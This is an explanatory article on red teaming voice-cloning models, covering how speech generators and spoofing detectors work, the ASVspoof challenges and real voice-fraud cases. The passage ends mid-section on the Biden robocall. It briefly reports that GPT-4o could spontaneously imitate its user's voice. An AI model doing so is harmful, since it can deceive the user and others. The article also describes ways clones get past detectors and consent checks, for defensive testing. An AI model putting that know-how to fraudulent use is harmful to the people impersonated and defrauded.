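# Red teaming voice generation models in the light of audio spoofing detection

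## Voice cloning, spoofing detection and red teaming: the background

Voice cloning is the generation of speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of that voice. Spoofing detection is the attempt to distinguish such speech from real human speech. Red teaming means testing a system by trying, with permission, to make it cause the harm it should prevent. All three are relevant when a company has built a voice cloning model and someone has to find out what a fraudster could do with it.

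*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) dates the first mainstream commercial use of synthetic speech to the automated telephone systems of the late 1990s. King thinks the term "voice cloning" probably comes from Junichi Yamagishi and his collaborators, who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Naturalness improved gradually for decades after that, but King considers the latest improvement a step change because listeners may now mistake synthetic speech for real speech.

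Early speaker verification systems, which automatically check that speakers are who they claim to be, accepted poor-quality synthetic speech before synthetic voices could fool people. They did so because speech generators and verifiers modelled the voice in much the same way. Research on defences began with this weakness and introduced two terms that the field still uses. Bona fide speech is what a person actually spoke, and spoofed speech has been generated or altered to pass as bona fide.

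### How a generator works

A generator is any system that produces synthetic speech, either from text (text-to-speech) or from a recording of a different speaker (voice conversion). Both kinds must output a waveform, a series of numbers that commonly has 24,000 values per second, and current models handle such long sequences poorly. Nearly all good systems therefore predict a compact description of the sound first and then convert it into a waveform.

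One such description is the mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy over time in each of typically 80 frequency bands. The other is a series of tokens from a neural codec, a neural network that compresses audio into entries from a fixed list and rebuilds the sound from them. Engineers designed most of these codecs for storage and transmission. King considers the most important approach to speech generation now to be a language model that predicts codec tokens, as a chatbot predicts pieces of words.

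The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such system. Its language model takes in the text as tokens, along with a sample of the speaker's voice, for which three seconds are enough. A speaker encoder can reduce the sample to an embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. Alternatively, the user can supply the sample with its transcript, and the model continues in the same manner, which preserves more of the person's rhythm and intonation. The model then produces 12.5 frames for each second of speech, with 16 tokens in each frame, or 200 tokens per second. The first token in each frame mostly carries what the voice is saying, and the other 15 add increasingly fine acoustic detail. A small decoder network turns the tokens into a waveform without waiting for later frames, so the smaller of the two model sizes can emit its first audio after 97 milliseconds.

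"Zero-shot" cloning means copying a new voice without changing the model. Commercial products also work this way. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), for example, describes cloning from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds with no retraining.

Three seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice largely because of the training data, which for Qwen3-TTS was more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. King argues that a short sample does not contain a person's whole way of speaking, and merely steers the model towards a voice it could already produce. His evidence is VALL-E, an earlier zero-shot model whose published samples failed to reproduce Scottish accents. VALL-E was trained on 50,000 hours of speech, about a hundredth as much as Qwen3-TTS, so Qwen3-TTS may not share its failures. King's argument is still a reason to test many kinds of speaker, since a model that clones one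 voice well may clone another badly.

Other systems use both kinds of description in sequence. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes how CosyVoice 3.0 does this. A language model first generates speech tokens for the new sentence. A second model then produces a mel spectrogram by flow matching, a method that transforms random noise into the wanted pattern over a series of steps. Finally, a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound waveform. The flow-matching model receives the speaker sample as tokens, a spectrogram and a speaker embedding.

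Most current generators also randomly vary how they say a sentence, so the same text and voice sample produce a different clip each time. Some clips skip words or drift from the target voice. Developers commonly check the output with a speech recogniser or speaker verifier and discard the failures, and an attacker can do the same. A test that generates only one clip per sentence therefore underestimates what an attacker can achieve by generating several and keeping the best.

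Voice conversion starts with an extra step, in which an encoder extracts the linguistic content from the source recording. The encoder is meant to discard the source speaker's identity, which is hard because pitch and timing carry both content and identity. A decoder then produces the same content in the target's voice. The most literal version transcribes the recording and feeds the transcript to a text-to-speech system. Faster versions can run during a conversation. King cites StreamVC, whose developers claim a delay of 71 milliseconds. Real-time systems can look ahead very little, so they mostly copy the source speaker's timing and intonation, and a good mimic's delivery is preserved in the output.

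Speech-editing models can also replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest unchanged, so a single "real" or "fake" label describes the whole clip poorly.

### How a detector works

A detector scores how likely a recording is to be bona fide; the older literature calls it a countermeasure. Detection is possible because, according to King, every waveform generator leaves traces in the signal, whether or not anyone can hear them. All current detectors have one part that extracts features from the recording and another that classifies them. Experts designed the features in earlier systems by hand, and some of those features remain useful, but most of the strongest recent systems start from a large network already trained on real speech.

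Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a fairly simple detector of this kind. Its front end is w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech encoder pre-trained by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden stretches of speech. The encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short frame. A pooling layer combines these into a single vector for the whole clip, giving some moments more weight than others. A small classifier then uses that vector to estimate the probability that the clip is spoofed.

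Besides saving labour, pre-training makes a detector less dependent on any particular generator, because the front end learns what real speech is like. A detector that learns only from known fakes tends to learn the quirks of the generators that made them, and then fails on unseen generators, whose output was absent from its training data. But developers still need fakes to train the whole system to separate real speech from fake. Amphion Team used 14 collections of spoofed speech from dozens of generators, drew equal numbers of clips from each generator so that none would dominate, and added five further collections of bona fide speech. King warns that adjusting the front end to known fakes in this way can raise accuracy on those generators and lower it on new ones. He finds more promise in methods that draw a tight boundary around bona fide speech and treat anything outside it as suspect.

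Codec traces can also cause false alarms. Internet calling services may adopt neural codecs for ordinary conversation, and genuine callers' voices would then carry these traces. A detector that had learned to treat them as signs of fakery would reject real people.

Using a detector's score to classify a clip requires choosing a threshold and knowing whether higher scores indicate bona fide or fake audio. In *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the latest in a series of public contests for detectors, higher scores mean a clip seems more likely to be bona fide, whereas Amphion Team's higher scores mean it seems more likely to be fake. Both conventions are common, and confusing them makes a good detector perform terribly.

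### The two errors and the equal error rate

A detector with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false rejection labels real speech as fake, and a false acceptance labels fake speech as real. Many papers use "miss" and "false alarm" instead, and readers need to check which error each term refers to. Wang and colleagues use "miss" for the rejection of a bona fide clip, but someone who thinks of a detector as an alarm for fakes would expect a miss to be a fake that went undetected.

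Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 real clips and 1,000 fake ones, and at some threshold it rejects 50 of the real clips and accepts 50 of the fakes. Both error rates are then 5%, which is the detector's equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, with 0% meaning perfect separation and 50% meaning the detector does no better than a coin toss. If the operator makes the threshold stricter so that only 10 fakes get through, the detector will reject more real clips, perhaps 100 or perhaps 400. The operator can't work out this number from the EER, because the EER describes the detector's errors at only one threshold.

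Finding that point also requires knowing which clips were fake. A tester with a labelled collection can look for the threshold at which the two rates meet, but a bank listening to a live call cannot. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason their contest no longer ranks detectors mainly by EER. The other is that the two errors are seldom equally harmful. A detector with an excellent EER can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that it makes poor decisions at a threshold fixed in advance.

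Most papers still report the EER, which allows rough comparisons on the same test. Teffic-Audio has an EER of 1.454% over 14 pooled public test sets, which would mean about 15 errors of each kind in the example above. However, some of those test sets come from the same collections as its training data, so the figure shows how well a current detector can do on broadly familiar data. A tester with a brand-new generator should not expect the same result.

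### Three questions that need three tools

"Is this voice real?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the speech is synthetic, which a detector tries to determine. The second is whether the voice belongs to the claimed speaker. A speaker verification system checks this by comparing the recording with an earlier one of that person, usually through embeddings, and accepts it if the two are similar enough. The third is whether a particular company's voice model made the clip. The company can check this if it adds a watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can recognise later, to all the audio it generates. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes the use of watermarking to trace audio back to Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-cloning model.

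Suppose that several callers to a bank all claim to be the same customer, and that a company, A, watermarks everything its model produces. If each tool did its own job perfectly, the results would be these:

| The recording | Detector | Speaker verification | Search for A's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer speaking | Bona fide | Match | Not found |
| Another person speaking | Bona fide | No match | Not found |
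| Clone of the customer from A's model | Spoofed | Match | Found |
| Clone of the customer from another generator | Spoofed | Match | Not found |
| Invented voice from A's model | Spoofed | No match | Found |

Only the detector distinguishes the customer from a clone made with a generator other than A's. The watermark search gives the same result for both, since the absence of A's mark shows at most that A's model was not the source. Speaker verification also gives the same result for both, which is a serious weakness in practice. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a verifier so strictly that it would almost never accept the wrong person, but it still accepted a large share of cloned clips. The verifier had been trained to tell people apart but not to detect synthetic speech.

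"False acceptance" is thus ambiguous when the tool is a verifier, which can wrongly accept either another person or a clone. A bank that knows how often its verifier accepts human impostors still knows almost nothing about how often it accepts clones. Wang and colleagues count the two errors separately when they test systems that combine verification with detection, which should accept only the real voice of the right person.

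### What it means to red team a voice model

Developers of voice generators normally measure how clear the generated speech is and how closely it resembles the target speaker. A red team can use the same measurements but treat closer resemblance as a greater risk, because it makes fraud more convincing. The team also looks for ways past the safeguards and checks whether anyone could recognise the result as fake, which ordinary benchmarks don't do.

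Whether imitating a voice counts as a failure depends on the product. A cloning service is supposed to imitate people, but it fails when it imitates someone who has not agreed. A conversational assistant has no reason to imitate its user. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, citing OpenAI's safety report, says that GPT-4o could do so spontaneously. More than 100 outside experts helped test the model.

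OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the red teaming of two voice models for live conversation. Internal and external testers worked in several languages and tried impersonation, identifying speakers by their voices, scams and distorting the audio, among other things. They ran a baseline round before the models had any safety training, then two more as the safeguards improved. In every round they tested the models without the system that checks conversations as they happen. The results therefore show how the models behave when that system fails, but not how well the finished product resists misuse. OpenAI found in the early rounds that the models already complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation, and focused instead on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It does not report the number of attempts or the success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how hard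 the testers tried to make the models impersonate anyone.

Red teaming a model that can clone voices takes six steps, and their order matters because each step supplies material for the ones after it.

1. **Attacks.** The testers decide which harms to attempt, preferably from records of real cases. Sharma and Dudas (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E*, drew on 569 incidents from sources that included fraud complaints to US authorities, and on 2,221 Reddit discussions, to build a classification of the risks.
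2. **Imitation.** They measure how well the model reproduces particular people in the conditions that those attacks involve. When Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, compared Qwen3-TTS with three other generators on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech, the type of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system did. Automatic measures also ranked the systems differently from human listeners.
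3. **Access.** They try to obtain a voice that they have no right to use. Microsoft requires customers to apply for access to cloning and to upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, a consent check that testers can try to get past. Qwen Team released its models for anyone to download, and a person who runs a copy at home meets no such check.
4. **Detection.** They give the cloned clips to detectors that have never met the generator, first as clean files and then after the phone lines, compression and tampering that a real fraud would involve.
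5. **Watermark.** If the model marks its output, they find out whether the mark survives the same treatment, and how often the matching detector finds it in speech that never carried it.
6. **Decision.** The company weighs the results together and settles whether to release the model, to whom, and with what limits. A detector that catches most clones may be an adequate backstop for a service that vets its customers and can close their accounts. It offers much less once the weights are public, because the company can no longer cut anyone off.

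## What the ASVspoof challenges have shown since 2015

Most of the public evidence on how well detectors work comes from ASVspoof, a series of challenges that university and industry researchers have organised since 2015. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification. Before then, research groups mostly tested detectors on their own recordings against a handful of attacks, so nobody could compare the results. In *ASVspoof 2015*, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015) saw the lack of shared data, protocols and metrics as a barrier to progress and set out to supply all three.

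Every edition follows roughly the same procedure. The organisers release training and development sets, or name existing ones, with labels that show which clips are bona fide. They then release an evaluation set without labels. Teams submit a score for every clip, and the organisers calculate the error rates. Many of the fakes in the evaluation set come from sources that are absent from the training set, so the challenge measures how well detectors handle unfamiliar sources. The organisers publish the labels afterwards, which helps later research but also lets developers tune their detectors to past evaluation sets.

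### 2015: synthesis and conversion

The first edition used clean recordings of 106 people. The organisers made fakes with ten generators, seven for voice conversion and three for text-to-speech. Five of these (S1 to S5) appeared in the training set, and the other five (S6 to S10) appeared only in the evaluation set. No speaker appeared in more than one set. The fakes raised the EER of a speaker verification system from about 2% to 36% for male voices and almost 40% for female voices.

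Sixteen teams entered. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) gives the winner's average EER as 0.408% on the five known generators, which the teams had trained on, and 2.013% on the five unknown ones. The next four teams all did much better than the winner on the known generators, with EERs as low as 0.003%, but much worse on the unknown ones, with EERs of 3.9% to 5.3%. Near-perfect results on known generators were already a poor guide to performance on unknown ones.

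S10 used MaryTTS, an open-source text-to-speech system that joins together snippets of recorded speech. In the experiments of *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016), S10 was the hardest unknown generator to detect, whatever the classifier or features, and its EERs were so high that they largely determined the average over the unknown generators. The winner's 2% average could therefore reflect almost no errors on four generators and an EER of 10% on the fifth. The paper tentatively attributes the difficulty to MaryTTS using no vocoder, whereas most of the other generators built their waveforms with the same one, STRAIGHT. A detector that had learned to find a vocoder's traces would find few of them in S10.

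Researchers later reduced the EER on S10 to 0.255%, according to Sahidullah and colleagues. By then they knew that S10 was the problem and could choose features to detect it. The improvement shows that MaryTTS speech is detectable, but it is little evidence that detectors would catch speech from the next unfamiliar generator.

### 2017: replayed recordings

A replay attack plays a recording of the real person to the system's microphone. It needs no expertise and can be very effective. In one early study that Sahidullah and colleagues review, spliced recordings of spoken digits raised a verifier's false acceptance rate from 1% to 89% for men and from 5% to 100% for women. Asking the speaker for an unpredictable phrase can help, since the attacker is unlikely to have a recording of it. But a voice cloning model can produce the phrase on demand, and an attacker can play a clone through a loudspeaker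 as easily as a recording.

Replay also poses a different problem for a detector because the speech is human and the only evidence of spoofing is how the extra microphone, loudspeaker and room have changed it.

For the 2017 edition, volunteers in four European countries replayed phrases that other people had recorded on phones and tablets. They used digital copies rather than covert recordings, so their attacks were probably cleaner than an eavesdropper's would be. The training set covered three combinations of room, loudspeaker and recording device, and the evaluation set covered more than fifty, with different people speaking and two additional sites.

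Of the 49 teams, the winner had an EER of 6.73%, the second team 12.34% and the tenth about 20%. Part of the rise in EER since 2015 comes from a stricter calculation. In 2015 the organisers computed an EER for each generator, each at its own threshold, and took the average. In 2017 they pooled all the clips, so one threshold had to serve for every condition, as it would in practice. The variety of conditions also seems to have been hard for detectors trained on three set-ups.

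### 2019: neural synthesis and a hidden test

By 2019 neural networks had transformed speech generation, and the organisers wanted to know whether detectors had kept up. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes 17 generators, some based on the neural systems WaveNet and Tacotron 2. Human listeners could not distinguish the best output from bona fide speech. Six generators supplied the training and development sets, and the evaluation set used the other 11 and two of those six. The organisers withheld the details of the generators until the challenge was over and prohibited the use of outside speech.

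Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that the winning system, which combined seven neural networks, had an EER of 0.22%. The runner-up had 1.86%, and the leading single-model entries had between 4% and 7%. Nautsch and colleagues concluded that detection had kept pace with synthesis.

Their breakdown by generator is less reassuring. They sorted the attacks into three groups: identical to the training attacks, sharing one component with a training attack, and entirely new. The leading detectors did about as well on the entirely new attacks as on the identical ones. The detectors did worse on attacks that shared one component, mostly because of A17, a voice conversion system. Its conversion model was the same kind as one in the training set, but A17 produced sound by filtering the source speaker's own waveform, while the training version used a vocoder. Like MaryTTS,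 A17 therefore reuses real human sound.

The organisers ranked teams by the tandem detection cost function, which combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker verifier. A score of 0 means no errors, and 1 means that the detector adds nothing. The winner scored 0.07 over all attacks and 0.44 on A17, but even a perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on A17 because of the verifier's own errors. The runner-up scored 0.78 on A17, so its detector did fail on that attack.

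MaryTTS also appeared in 2019, this time in both the training and evaluation sets. It was no longer the hardest attack for any of the leading systems to detect.

The same edition included a replay task, whose results were much more falsely reassuring. The organisers simulated replay in software so that they could vary one factor at a time, using 27 acoustic environments and nine replay set-ups. Replayed speech passes through a room twice, once on its way to the attacker's recorder and again on playback, and the extra reverberation helps reveal it. The best team had an EER of 0.39%.

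But the organisers had also hidden real replayed recordings from three rooms among the test files and left them out of the ranking. On those recordings the winner's EER was 30.74%. The organisers' simple baseline had an EER of 11.04% on simulated replay and 12.73% on real replay, and the second figure was lower than any leading system's. Nautsch and colleagues suspect that the leading systems had overfitted the simulation or could not cope with background noise, which the simulation lacked. Results in the quieter rooms were closer to those on simulated replay, which supports the second explanation.

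### 2021: phone lines and online audio

The fourth edition added some of the distortion that the earlier synthesis tests lacked. The organisers' evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), describes one task in which both bona fide and spoofed speech were sent over telephone and internet calling networks. A new deepfake task used compressed audio and did not involve speaker verification, since a fake clip on social media only has to convince people. Replay continued as a third task.

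The organisers provided no new training data for the 2021 challenge. Teams had to use the 2019 sets, as *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) notes, so the test contained attacks and distortions that were absent from the data the organisers had given them. In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) nevertheless found that results on the telephone and deepfake tasks were close to those of earlier editions, and called them extremely encouraging.

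*ASVspoof 2021: Towards Spoofed and Deepfake Speech Detection in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a longer analysis of the 54 teams' entries, found that detectors in the deepfake task were somewhat resilient to compression but did not generalise across source datasets, the collections of original recordings used to make the test clips. The 2019 synthesis task had used a single collection of English sentences that people read aloud in a nearly echo-free room. The 2021 edition added material from a separate voice conversion challenge. A detector trained on only one collection of real speech may well learn to identify real speech partly by the sound of that collection's microphones and rooms.

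### ASVspoof 5: more speakers and tuned attacks

ASVspoof 5 took place in 2024, and Wang and colleagues published their full analysis in 2026. The challenge replaced the studio recordings of about 100 people with audiobook readings by nearly 2,000, who recorded on their own equipment in their own rooms. The evaluation set for detectors contained 138,688 bona fide clips and 542,086 spoofed ones.

The organisers also built the attacks in a way that resembles red teaming. They divided the speech into three parts with different speakers, as Wang and colleagues explain in their first summary of the challenge. One group of contributors built text-to-speech systems from the first part, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors and a stand-in verifier on the output. A second group built generators from the second part, tested the cloned voices on the stand-ins, and adjusted the generators to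 get past them. They then cloned the speakers in the third part, and these clones became the development and evaluation attacks. In earlier editions, the organisers had checked only that the fakes could fool a verifier.

The training set contained eight attacks, the development set eight and the evaluation set 16. No attack appeared in more than one set, but several evaluation attacks were closely related to development attacks. A21, for example, was a development generator with a new vocoder. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks applied adversarial filters, which alter a clip to mislead a detector or a verifier.

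The organisers also cut the silence from the beginning and end of each evaluation clip. Silence had helped detectors on the 2015 data, probably because many generators replaced pauses with noise. That kind of clue can raise a detector's score without making it better at recognising synthetic speech.

Teams could enter under a closed or an open condition. The closed condition limited them to the challenge's own training set. The open condition allowed outside data and large pre-trained speech models, provided that these shared no speakers or clips with the evaluation set. This restriction excluded some popular models because their training data included evaluation speakers.

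### The results

The best open entry had an EER of 2.59%, while the organisers' two baselines had EERs of 29.12% and 36.04%. The gap to the better baseline exaggerates the winner's advantage, because that baseline followed the closed rules, under which the best entry had an EER of 8.61%. The baselines' poor results are still informative, because both were well-regarded detectors that had performed competitively on earlier ASVspoof data.

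Results from teams that entered both conditions give a fairer idea of how much the open rules helped. The open winner had an EER of 14.33% in the closed condition. Another team's EER fell from 26.17% in the closed condition to 3.42% in the open one. A third team entered the same system, which had no pre-trained model, in both conditions. Its EER of 9.18% placed it second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one. Pre-training is the most likely cause of most of the improvement.

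The winning system was also an ensemble of six detectors. Among the open teams that described their systems, the best single detector had an EER of 5.56%, about twice the winner's. A company that can run only one model should expect an EER closer to 5.56%, even on this data.

The organisers ranked the 53 teams by a weighted cost instead of the EER. They assumed that 5% of clips would be spoofed and that accepting a fake would be ten times as costly as rejecting a real person. That gives

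cost = 1.90 × false rejection rate + false acceptance rate,

where 1.90 is (1 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.05). False rejections carry the larger weight because real clips are 19 times as common, even though each false acceptance does more harm. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that accepts everything scores 1. Like the EER, the ranking uses a threshold chosen with the answers in hand, in this case the one that gives the lowest cost. At the threshold that the organisers had fixed beforehand, the winner's scores would have accepted every clip.

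A second task combined detection with speaker verification. The organisers' verifier had an EER of about 5% when the impostors were human, and far higher EERs when they were clones. Adding a baseline detector barely helped against these unfamiliar clones. On a similar cost scale, the combined system scored 0.68 and the verifier alone 0.69. The best closed entry reduced the cost to 0.28, and the best open entry to about 0.08.

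### Why an old generator was the hardest

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was A19, which was MaryTTS again. The easiest were A21 and A29, both modern zero-shot systems. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was A28, a pre-trained copy of the zero-shot system YourTTS.

MaryTTS is a concatenative system that uses an approach from the 1990s. It cuts recordings of a speaker into short units, each running from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. To produce a new sentence, it looks for a sequence of units that fits the text and joins smoothly, then blends neighbouring units over a single cycle of the voice's vibration. Listeners may notice odd rhythm or jumps in pitch, but the sound between the joins is recorded human speech.

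All eight attacks in the ASVspoof 5 training set were neural text-to-speech systems. A detector trained only on them could do well by detecting traces of neural waveform generation, which MaryTTS does not leave. The development set included one concatenative system, but teams in the closed condition could use that set only to check their detectors.

The record of MaryTTS across the editions fits this explanation:

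| Test | Could teams train on MaryTTS speech? | How hard it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No | Hardest |
| 2019 | Yes | Not the worst case for any leading system |
| ASVspoof 5, closed | No | Hardest |
| ASVspoof 5, open | Yes, from outside data | Among the easiest |

The detectors and the other attacks changed every time, so this is not a controlled experiment. The open result has two possible causes. Pre-trained models may have learned enough about real speech to detect bad joins, or some teams may have trained on older fakes such as the 2019 set, which contains MaryTTS clips. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), a newer system that combines verification and detection still gave some MaryTTS clips scores that overlapped with those of human speakers.

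The main lesson for testing voice models is that realism and detectability need separate measurements. A detector trained on similar generators may easily catch a clone that fools every listener, but it may miss a crude clone that lacks the traces it was trained to detect. Detection appears to depend more on how much the generator differs from those in the detector's training data than on how good the clone sounds.

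Unfamiliarity does not fully explain which generators are hard to detect. YourTTS had a cost of 0.33 in the open condition, a third of the cost of accepting every clip, even though a version of it was in the development set and teams could check their detectors against it. It is also older than XTTS, the system behind A29. Wang and colleagues give no reason for the result. A tester could not have predicted it from the generator's age or type, and would have had to run the clips through the detectors.

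### Retesting the leaders on older data

After the challenge, the organisers invited the five leading open teams to run their detectors on other collections. Four accepted, though not the winner. Each detector scored 3,000 bona fide and 3,000 spoofed clips from each of several earlier ASVspoof sets and from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video sites. The EERs, in per cent, were:

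| Test set | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthesis and conversion | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

Every figure outside ASVspoof 5 is above 10% except T43's on In-the-Wild, but T43 had the worst results of the four on the 2019 and 2021 telephone sets. The 2015 fakes were nine years old when ASVspoof 5 took place, and teams in 2015 had caught nearly all of them.

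A bad choice of threshold cannot explain the increase, because each EER is calculated at the threshold where the two error rates are equal on that test set. Error rates could be higher with a threshold fixed in advance. The real speech may also have been unfamiliar to the detectors, since the older ASVspoof sets used studio recordings and these detectors had trained for a challenge based on audiobooks. An EER alone does not show whether the fakes or the real speech caused the difficulty, but a tester can find out by pairing the same fakes with real speech from two or more sources.

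### Mixing the training sets

If unfamiliar data is the problem, more varied training data might solve it. Wang and colleagues tried this with a single detector that had a pre-trained front end. They trained it on different combinations of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets and tested each version on 14 collections. The pooled column below gives the EER, in per cent, over all 14 together:

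| Training data | Pooled | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26.0 | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| 2019 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 2015 and 2019 | 23.2 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| 2015 and ASVspoof 5 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

ASVspoof 5, the newest training set, was the best single choice, and adding the 2015 data to it gave the lowest pooled EER. But adding the 2015 data to the 2019 data slightly raised the pooled EER, and combining the 2019 data with ASVspoof 5 gave about 14%, with or without the 2015 data. Training on the best mixture also gave a higher EER on ASVspoof 5 itself than training on ASVspoof 5 alone, and its EER on other collections varied from about 2% to above 25%.

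The plain detector trained only on ASVspoof 5 did much worse than the four leading systems on ASVspoof 5, at 10.6% against 3.3% to 4.3%. But it did much better on In-the-Wild, at 2.5% against 6.9% to 14.7%, and it also beat all four on the 2019 set and both 2021 sets. The comparison is rough because the leading systems were tested on only a sample of each collection. Still, the pattern suggests that the leading teams spent some of their effort fitting their systems to the challenge.

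A good score on a test set therefore means less each year, because attackers move on to newer generators and detectors adapt to the set. An old set is not enough on its own, since baselines that did well on earlier data failed on ASVspoof 5. It is still worth keeping, because in the retest the new detectors had become worse at detecting fakes that attackers can still make with free software. A tester needs both old and new generators, as well as the date and training data of any detector whose score is used as evidence.

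### The organisers' own caveats

ASVspoof 5 has far more speakers than its predecessors, but they are all reading audiobooks in English. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be very different from the speech that detectors have to handle in use. A frightened relative on the phone hesitates, interrupts and shouts, which audiobook readers rarely do. Wang and colleagues also warn that detectors that work well in English may do worse in languages they were not trained on. Uniform recordings do help in training, because they make a detector more likely to learn the traces of the generators than differences between microphones. Wang and colleagues would keep some of that control in training data and put more variety into the tests.

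Their other main concern is that the leading detectors are increasingly alike. Most of the top closed entries fed mel spectrograms or raw waveforms into a few standard networks, and nearly all the top open entries started from one of two pre-trained models, wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. The 53 teams' entries therefore amount to far fewer independent attempts, and a clone that gets past one leading detector may get past several others for the same reason.

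The similarity has limits, however, as no system in the closed condition was best against every attack, and the order of the top three sometimes reversed from one attack to the next. A red team that tests its clones on only one detector may learn more about that detector's weaknesses than about the voice model. A second detector is most useful when its front end and training data differ from the first's.

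## Choosing the attacks to test from recorded frauds

The ASVspoof organisers chose their attacks to cover many kinds of generator, so their results show which generators are hard to detect, but not how much speech a fraud needs, whether the voice has to answer questions, or who has to believe it. Reports of real frauds are the best source for those details, which a red team can build its tests around.

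A tester should note five things about each case. The channel determines what sound quality to test, and the victim's relationship to the imitated person determines who should judge the clone. The loss shows how much is at stake, and the way the fraud came to light shows which safeguard worked. The fifth is the evidence that a voice was cloned, which the tester should examine most carefully. Victims rarely record calls, so many reports of AI fraud rely on someone's memory of a familiar voice.

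### A British energy firm, 2019

In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a phone call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent €220,000. The Wall Street Journal first reported the case in *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), relying on the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which declined to name the firm.

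Besides mimicking a voice, the fraudsters knew the director's name, said that a quick payment would spare the company late-payment fines, and emailed the bank details, according to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald. The South China Morning Post's *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist*, which reprints the opening of the same report, adds that the director found the request "rather strange" but felt he had no choice because the voice was so lifelike.

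The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the director became suspicious and phoned his boss. While they were talking, the fraudster impersonating the boss called and demanded to speak to the director. The first payment had gone from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere. Investigators identified no suspects, and the insurer covered the whole loss.

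The evidence of cloning is weak. Nobody recorded the call, and the insurer did not know what software the fraudsters had used. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed they had used a commercial voice generator. He tried one on his own voice and thought the result sounded real, which suggests only that cloning was feasible in 2019. The director recognised a slight German accent and the melody of his boss's speech, but a good human mimic could have reproduced both. The case is still a useful model for a test because the fraud needed a voice that could hold a conversation, however the fraudsters produced it.

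The security company Symantec told the Post that it had found at least three cases of fraudsters mimicking executives, one with losses in the millions. It named no victims, and the energy firm may be among them. Symantec researcher Saurabh Shintre said that some thieves blamed glitches and delays on being in a lift, in a car or in a rush to catch a flight. A clone with audible faults can therefore still work if the caller has an excuse for them.

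### Two video conferences in Hong Kong, 2024

The engineering firm Arup lost far more to a fraud that used a recording. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email about confidential transactions in the name of the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference where the officer and several colleagues appeared to be present, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million. Fortune (2024) puts the sum at US$25.6 million and reported in May that the victim was Arup.

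Police told reporters that everyone in the conference except the victim was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that police believed that the fraudsters had made the conference in advance from public video and audio of the officer, and that the employee never interacted with anyone in it. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. Dezeen reported that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters.

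A police finding is stronger evidence than an insurer's belief, although neither police account describes any analysis of the audio. It is also unclear whether the voices alone would have deceived the employee, because the employee saw familiar faces too.

The same government reply describes a similar fraud that May. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and sent nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police believed the fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. The reply does not explain how the fraudster could keep up a meeting that long with altered footage, or how the victim discovered the fraud.

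If the police are right, neither fraud needed a model that could respond in real time. A developer who considers a voice model safe because it is too slow for conversation would overlook the case with the largest loss here.

### A recorded message to New Hampshire voters, 2024

The strongest evidence of cloning comes from the robocalls that imitated President Biden two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million. The order reconstructs the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer.

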